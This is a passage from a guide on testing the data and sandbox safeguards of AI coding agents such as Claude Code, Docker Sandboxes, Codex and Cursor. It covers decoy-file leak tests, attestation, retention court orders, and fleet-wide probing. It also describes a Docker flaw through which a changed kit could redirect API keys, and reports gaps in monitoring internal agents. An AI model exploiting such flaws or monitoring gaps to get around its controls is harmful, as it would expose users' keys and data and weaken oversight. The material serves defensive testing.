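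| Does the telemetry opt-out work? | Whether the telemetry traffic stops | What the vendor records about the remaining requests |
| Does the training opt-out work? | That the account setting is off | Whether the vendor obeys it |
| Does the vendor delete prompts on time? | Nothing | Everything |

The training opt-out differs from the telemetry opt-out because the tool has to send the model the same prompt whether or not the vendor later trains on it. The customer should therefore expect identical traffic before and after opting out, which is no evidence either way about whether the vendor honors the choice.

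Claude Code's telemetry setting is a good test case. The tester records a short session with the default settings, sets `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, and repeats the session. The metrics and error reports should stop, but requests to the model should continue. Then she asks the agent to fetch a web page. Before the fetch, Claude Code sends the page's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist. Anthropic documents that the telemetry setting doesn't affect this check. A separate setting, `skipWebFetchPreflight`, turns the check off, which also removes the blocklist's protection.

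Two details could mislead her. Claude Code caches each result for five minutes, so if she repeats the fetch within that time, the check won't run, whatever the setting. Using a new hostname each time avoids this. With Anthropic's own API, the check and the model requests also go to the same host, so she has to read the requests, not just list the hosts, to tell them apart.

### A decoy file

Suppose a team has told Claude Code never to read a payroll file and wants to know whether the file's contents still reach the model provider. The tester creates a decoy file with the same protection, a Read deny rule with the sandbox on, and puts in it an invented phrase that occurs nowhere else, such as "heron quartz 4471". The tester then puts a different invented phrase in a second, unprotected file.

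1. She routes Claude Code through her gateway, which records complete requests.
2. She asks the agent to read the unprotected file and confirms that its phrase appears in the gateway's log. This is the control.
3. She gives the agent ordinary tasks that might lead it to the decoy, such as summarising the project or finding out where it calculates salaries.
4. She searches the log for the decoy's phrase, and separately for its file name.

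| In the gateway's log | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The decoy's phrase | The contents left the machine, so the protection failed in this configuration |
| Only the decoy's file name | The agent probably listed the directory; there is no sign that it sent the contents |
| The control phrase but nothing from the decoy | These requests did not contain the decoy's phrase in readable form |
| Neither phrase | The gateway is not recording properly, and the test shows nothing |

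The phrase may appear in twenty requests even if the agent read the file only once, because the harness resends the conversation so far with every request. The earliest of those requests should show which tool call read the file. Claude Code also keeps plain-text transcripts on the developer's machine for 30 days by default, and these can help trace the call. The gateway's log needs protection too, since it holds a readable copy of all the code the agent sent.

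A clean log covers only the tasks the tester tried and the traffic that passed through the gateway. If the team relies on an instruction instead of a deny rule, one clean session proves little. By the calculation used for classifiers, she would need 59 independent clean sessions to rule out a leak in 5% or more of sessions. Cursor could upload the decoy before anyone types a prompt, because indexing uploads the project's code in small chunks, so she would have to start recording on the developer's machine before opening the project.

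If the phrase does appear, the test also shows only that the vendor received it, not whether the vendor stored it or trained on it. To check for training, the tester could ask a later model to complete the phrase. A correct answer would be strong evidence of training, provided the phrase had never appeared anywhere else. A wrong answer would mean very little, because models do not memorise most text that appears only once in their training data.

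### How a court order overrode a deletion promise

A vendor may be unable to keep its promise even if it intends to. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to delete a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it. The New York Times and other news organisations, which were suing the company over copyright, wanted the logs as possible evidence.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the plaintiffs' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws. On 13 May, Wang (2025) noted in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order. She directed it to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

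According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI asked the district judge to reconsider, and he refused on 26 June, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

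The parties agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, lifted it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of named websites. A user outside those regions who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore couldn't count on it being erased, even after the order ended. OpenAI stated that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

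The order shows why a promise not to store data is stronger than a promise to delete it later. OpenAI had no stored prompts from its zero-retention customers to preserve, but under the 30-day promise it still held data that the court could order it to keep. The order would have covered data from a coding tool that used OpenAI's API without zero retention, whatever the tool's maker had told its customers.

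The case also shows how hard it is to establish what a company has deleted. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The news organisations had lawyers and a court that could compel answers, which an ordinary customer does not have.

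### Remote attestation

Remote attestation would let a customer check part of what happens on the server. It is a proof, signed by the server's hardware, of which software the server is running. The details vary between processors, but it generally works like this:

1. The server loads its software into a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts this area, so even the server's operator cannot read it.
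2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The customer's program sends the server a random number.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number and an encryption key belonging to the protected software. It signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The customer's program checks the signature. It checks the random number to make sure that the report is new, and compares the fingerprint with that of a version somebody has inspected.
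6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the protected software can read it.

For a large language model, the graphics processors that run the model need the same protection.

Attestation identifies the code, but it doesn't show that the code deletes anything. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that it doesn't save prompts or send them to another server. If it does send them, the customer needs attestation for that server too. She also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in this kind of hardware.

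Within those limits, attestation would be much better evidence of non-retention than a certificate or a SOC 2 report, because the customer's program can check it before each session. It would also have let customers detect a change made to comply with an order like Wang's. To start saving prompts, the vendor would have had to change the software, which would have changed the fingerprint, and customers' programs could then have refused to connect.

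Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers that handle some of the iPhone's AI requests. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple lets outside researchers inspect that software. None of the three coding tools lists anything similar among its data protections. Cursor offers enterprise customers audit logs and customer-controlled encryption keys, but neither proves which code handles a prompt.

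Coding-tool vendors would have to let somebody inspect the software that serves their models, which they may regard as a trade secret. Anthropic's retention rule is another obstacle. Attestation can't show that a server keeps nothing if the vendor needs 30 days of prompts to look for misuse. It could at most show that the server follows the stated limits. For now, Anthropic records every human access to this data in a log that its reviewers cannot alter, and eligible customers can receive access logs. But Anthropic runs the logging system, so customers still have to rely on the company's own account.

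### When a stated protection is missing

Regulators can demand internal documents that customers never see. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a deceptive claim, one likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to show that anyone's data leaked.

The best-known precedent is the FTC's case against Zoom, the video-meeting company. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants can decrypt a meeting. In its November 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that Zoom had made this claim since at least 2016 but held keys that could have given it access to meetings. According to the complaint, Zoom also provided weaker encryption than the 256-bit encryption it had promised, and left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although it had told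 customers that it encrypted them as soon as a meeting ended.

Outsiders could check some of Zoom's security claims. In April 2020 researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, examined Zoom's traffic and found 128-bit encryption keys. They could not have found the unencrypted recordings this way, because those were on Zoom's servers. Outsiders examining a coding tool's traffic likewise could not tell whether the company kept data longer than it promised.

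Zoom settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting its security and required a security programme with an independent assessment every two years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it included no fine and no compensation for customers.

Two later cases involved AI and promises closer to those that coding tools make. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo app used face recognition. The company had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its voice assistant Alexa, after the government alleged that it had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests.

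The Everalbum order is the more useful precedent for "we do not train on your code", because it required the company to delete what it had built by breaking its promise. But enforcement comes late, as Zoom had made its encryption claim for about four years before the FTC acted. A customer whose source code has already been used to train a model may not want to wait that long.

A business customer can often sue for breach if the promise is in the contract. A help page is weaker protection because the vendor can rewrite it. GitHub gave users of its individual plans 30 days' notice before it began training on their data. A company that depends on a promise about training or retention should have it written into the signed terms, along with its exceptions and the models it covers.

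## Checking safeguards across an organisation and over time

A test of Claude Code's sandbox covers one version, on one machine, with one set of settings. Soldani checked his handbook against version 2.1.241 of Claude Code on 23 August 2026 and against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, 81 version numbers and 81 days later. In the same period Anthropic added 41 pages to the documentation and removed 29, leaving 203. A company with hundreds of developers therefore needs to repeat its tests routinely and detect when a machine no longer matches the one it tested.

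### Why a passed test expires

Updates are the most obvious reason to recheck safeguards. Docker released four versions of Docker Sandboxes, its virtual machines for coding agents, between 3 and 24 November 2026. One stopped sandboxes from copying text to the developer's clipboard unless the developer opts in. Another made the rules for web addresses ignore capitalisation, and Docker told customers to review any rule that relied on it. The built-in agents now come from packages that Docker publishes online under the label "latest", so an agent's package can change while the installed version of Docker Sandboxes stays the same. A test record should therefore identify both the package and the Docker Sandboxes version.

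Defaults can change within days. On 24 July Docker added a way to connect to a sandbox over SSH, a standard remote login method. Five days later it released a patch that stopped these connections from passing the developer's API keys into the sandbox by default. If a team had confirmed in early July that its sandboxes held no keys, that result would no longer have been true for any developer who had keys set on her machine and connected over SSH between the two releases.

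Sometimes a fault exists in only one version. Docker reported that version 4.46.0 of Docker Desktop, its program for running containers, ignored the configuration for one of its security restrictions. Version 4.47.0 fixed this in September 2025. A customer who tested only the versions immediately before and after 4.46.0 would have missed the fault.

A restart can also undo a control. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker Sandboxes blocked one type of network traffic when it created a sandbox's network, but did not reapply the block when it rebuilt the network after a restart. The same probe could therefore pass before a restart and fail after it on the same version.

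A developer who downloads her colleagues' latest work may receive a new settings file with it. A team can have its build system flag any change to these files and rerun the probes before the change reaches everyone.

### An approval that outlived what was approved

Docker Sandboxes keeps API keys outside the virtual machine, and a proxy on the developer's computer adds the real key to outgoing requests. Third-party kits, which are packages that set up an agent, specify the keys they need and the domains that should receive them. When a developer first runs such a kit, she approves those domains and Docker saves her answer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker asks for approval again if a kit later requests domains that the saved answer doesn't cover.

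From version 0.43.0 onwards, Docker Sandboxes did not work as promised. According to the Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* from IT之家, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that on later runs it checked only whether the developer had approved the service, and no longer compared the destination with what she had approved. A kit that changed after approval could therefore cause a key to be sent to a destination she had never agreed to. The fault affected 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

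Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats a saved approval with no destinations as missing. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. It advises users to replace any key that may have leaked, because the update does not invalidate stolen keys.

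All of this could happen with the virtual machine's boundary intact. An ordinary test of the approval request would have passed, because the request appeared on the first run. A tester could have found the fault only by approving something harmless, changing what she had approved, and checking whether the request appeared again. The same test is worth running on any approval that a tool stores, such as trust in a folder, an allow rule for a script, or consent to an MCP server.

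One remedy is to tie each approval to a fingerprint of the approved item, so that the approval lapses when the item changes. Docker had moved in this direction two weeks earlier, warning in the notes for version 0.54.0 that users might have to confirm existing kit permissions again because the permission checks now used stronger fingerprints. The drawback is more prompts, and people who approve nearly all of them may also approve a malicious change. For important keys, an administrator should review the change before the new kit reaches developers.

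### A routine for the whole organisation

1. Write down the required settings and the expected result of each probe, and keep both under version control. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a difference is a fault or a decision.
2. Deliver the managed settings and confirm that they reached every machine. In Claude Code, `/status` does this for one session. For a whole company, device-management software can report a fingerprint of the settings file from each laptop.
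3. Test each method of delivery. Docker disclosed in 2025 that Docker Desktop did not enforce an administrator's list of approved image sources when the list arrived through a macOS configuration profile. The policy was on the machine, but users could still download from elsewhere.
4. Record the version that is running, which may differ from the one installed if a background program has not restarted. In August 2026 Docker changed its Windows installer to stop the background program during upgrades, so that both halves of the product end up on the same version.
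5. Send records of permission decisions and mode changes to a server that neither the developers nor the agent can alter.
6. Compare those records with others that the coding tool did not write, such as firewall logs or the code-hosting service's list of pushes.
7. Rerun the probes after every update, and after a restart or a change of settings.

Claude Code gets a new version almost every day, so the last step is practical only if a script does most of it. A company can keep one reference machine for each operating system, run the script on new versions there, and release a version to everyone else once it passes. This delays security fixes as well as new faults. It seems reasonable to limit the delay to a day or two for routine updates and to release fixes for published vulnerabilities faster.

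Policy changes can also take time to take effect. Docker Sandboxes fetches an organisation's policies at intervals and, since August, immediately when a user signs in. A probe that runs straight after an administrator changes a policy may still be testing the old one.

### What the records contain

OpenTelemetry is a standard format in which programs send records of their activity to a central server. According to Soldani, Claude Code can export permission decisions, mode changes, connections to outside services, plugin loads, logins and refusals by the model in this format. All events from one prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct what followed from it. Codex can export similar records, including decisions about tool calls and the results of those calls, once an administrator configures the export.

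Soldani writes that an organisation with this export turned on "can answer an auditor". It can tell the auditor what the harness decided, but not necessarily whether the decision had the intended effect. In the Docker fault, for example, the policy log recorded an ordinary permitted connection and did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request, according to IT之家.

Since version 0.37.0, Docker has recorded the outcome of each permitted connection alongside the decision to allow it, including whether the connection succeeded and how long it took. This helps to distinguish an action that was only allowed from one that took place, but the record still doesn't show what the connection carried.

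Records also omit some connection attempts. When a Claude Code hook contacts an unapproved host, the sandbox has no refusal to record, because hooks run outside it. Records of refusals may also be incomplete. Docker's August release notes describe a change that made some blocked connections appear in the policy log even if the program had ended the attempt early. In November, Docker explained that when a sandbox is not allowed to send UDP traffic, only the first 20 refused destinations get their own log entries, and the rest share one. Counting entries would therefore underestimate the number of destinations tried.

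The harness writes its own records, so a bug that makes it overlook a rule will probably also leave no refusal in the log. Comparison with an independent record can expose this:

| Harness's record | Firewall or system record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | No such action | The control probably worked |
| Refused | The action took place | The control failed, or the action took another route |
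| Allowed | No such action | The command failed, or acted somewhere the second record does not cover |
| Nothing | The action took place | A component outside the control acted, the developer did it herself, or the export is broken |
| Nothing | No such action | No evidence about the control |

The fourth row is the hardest to interpret because a developer and her agent normally share one account on the laptop, and their traffic looks the same at the firewall. Running the agent in a container with its own network address, or giving it its own login for the code-hosting service, makes it possible to tell them apart.

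An administrator also needs to know that each machine still exports its records to the central server. She can have a script attempt one forbidden but harmless action on each machine every week, and check that a record of the refusal reaches the server. If it doesn't, either the control or the record has failed. Without this test, missing records would look like good behaviour.

### An example with 500 developers

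Suppose a company has 500 developers with one laptop each: 300 on macOS, 140 on Linux and 60 on Windows with WSL2. Contractors manage 20 of the Linux laptops themselves. All 500 laptops should run Claude Code with the sandbox turned on and retries outside the sandbox turned off.

Cheap checks should cover all 500 machines. Each laptop reports daily which version is running, the fingerprint of its managed settings, whether the sandbox's required software is present, and when it last sent an activity record. Live probes take more effort, so the company runs them on a sample. The size of the sample depends on how rare a fault it needs to find:

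| Faulty machines among the 500 | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 25 | 56 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 1 | 475 |

A sample of 56 laptops is enough to find a widespread fault but nearly useless for finding a single faulty laptop, so the daily report has to cover every machine. The sample must be random, and the company should draw a new one each time so that it doesn't keep checking the same laptops.

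A random sample can also miss a small group. A sample of 56 machines has about a 9% chance of including none of the contractors' 20 machines, which are the most likely to differ from the rest. The company should deliberately add several of those, and at least one machine for any combination of operating system, version and delivery method that the sample missed. These additions don't count towards the 56 in the calculation because they weren't chosen at random.

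The company also has to decide in advance what counts as an exception:

| Finding | Exception? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop in use has sent no report for two working days | Yes | Contact the developer; suspend the agent's access if nobody can explain the gap |
| The settings fingerprint differs | Yes | Restore the settings and run the probes |
| The version predates a published security fix | Yes | Update, run the probes and replace any keys the flaw could have exposed |
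| A probe's marker file appears outside the project | Yes, urgent | Stop the agent on that laptop and look for the same cause on others |
| The model declined the probe | Not yet | Repeat it; there is no result |
| A developer has an extra writable directory, with an approval that has not expired | No | Probe a neighbouring directory to check that the permission is no wider than intended |

Suppose the marker appears on one of the 56 randomly chosen laptops, which runs Linux. One failure in the sample is consistent with anywhere from one to about 40 faulty laptops, so repairing that laptop is not enough. The administrator finds that an operating-system upgrade removed bubblewrap, which the sandbox needs, and that the managed settings lacked the entry that makes Claude Code exit when bubblewrap is missing. She searches the daily reports for other laptops without the package and finds 11.

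She suspends the agent on all 12 laptops, restores the package and adds the missing entry for the whole company. She then repeats the probes, including one on a machine where she has deliberately removed bubblewrap. Next, she reviews what the agent did on each of the 12 laptops after its sandbox last worked. The daily reports show her the date the package was removed. Without them, she would have to review all activity since each laptop last passed a probe, which might have been the day it was set up if it wasn't in earlier samples.

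Approved exceptions need an owner and an end date. A developer may have a good reason to let the agent write to a second directory for two weeks, but if nobody removes the permission, the agent will still have it after the developer no longer needs it.

### Outside auditors

The team that chose the settings has an interest in finding that they work, so a company may want an outsider to repeat the exercise. The independence of the outsider's finding depends largely on who pays her and can dismiss her, who chooses the tests and machines, what she may inspect, and who can edit or delay her report. If the administrator gives her a list of ten laptops to test, he may have chosen the ones most likely to pass, regardless of who pays her. Drawing her own sample from the complete inventory allows her to apply the results to the whole fleet.

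AI laboratories have begun to negotiate similar terms with outside evaluators. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to price model use. Two arrangements from late 2026 go further than occasional reviews. Anthropic described the first in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described the second in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

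| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Payment | METR's policy is to accept none | METR's policy is the same, but does not bind the other three |
| Access and choice of tests | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Editing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
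| Blocking or delay | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's terms appear stronger on access, since an evaluator who can see what an employee sees may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope. However, a right of access is not quite a right to choose the tests. The terms also apply only to METR, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI uses four organisations, so the overall findings depend less on one evaluator's judgement, but OpenAI has some say in what each assessor examines because they agree the scope together.

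Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Both have daily access, but METR's staff are there by agreement, while examiners have a legal right to be there. National banks in the United States cannot send examiners away, even though the banks pay the fees that fund their regulator. Independence probably depends more on who can end the arrangement than on where the money comes from.

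Readers can judge redactions more easily when the evaluator explains how important they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also published the original and updated versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can compare its opinion before and after the revision.

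All this work concerns the AI laboratories more than the product on a customer's machine. The *Frontier Risk Report* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review of Anthropic's report concerned catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. In October, METR also reported on how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a form of model training, when the test began. A customer should look for similar gaps in coverage at her own company, but this finding doesn't show whether Codex's sandbox starts on her Linux laptops. She could still ask for comparable terms when she hires an auditor to check that.

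### What the Accord and the Cyber Resilience Act require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is not one of the six.

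Hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor will examine. The standards could require a company to test its coding tool's sandbox before each release, and the auditor could then check that it had done so. But as of early December, the deadlines require only that a company have an auditor and a safety team, so news that a vendor has met them is not evidence about its safeguards.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law and covers software supplied commercially in the EU, which should include a coding tool installed on a developer's machine. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first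 two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

These duties begin only after someone has exploited a flaw or an incident has occurred, so they do not test whether a safeguard works. If a researcher finds a flaw and demonstrates it with her own test key, as in the Docker case, the vulnerability report is not required unless there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. It may also not be required if a safeguard fails open on a few hundred laptops and nobody exploits the failure.

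From 11 December 2027, the Act's main requirements will oblige manufacturers to supply products in a secure default configuration and test their security regularly, although most will be able to assess their own compliance. Regulators may then have to decide whether a coding tool whose sandbox is off by default counts as secure. Until then, the notices to users are the most useful part of the Act for an organisation's checks, because each one identifies a product for which the company should install updates, replace exposed keys and rerun its probes.
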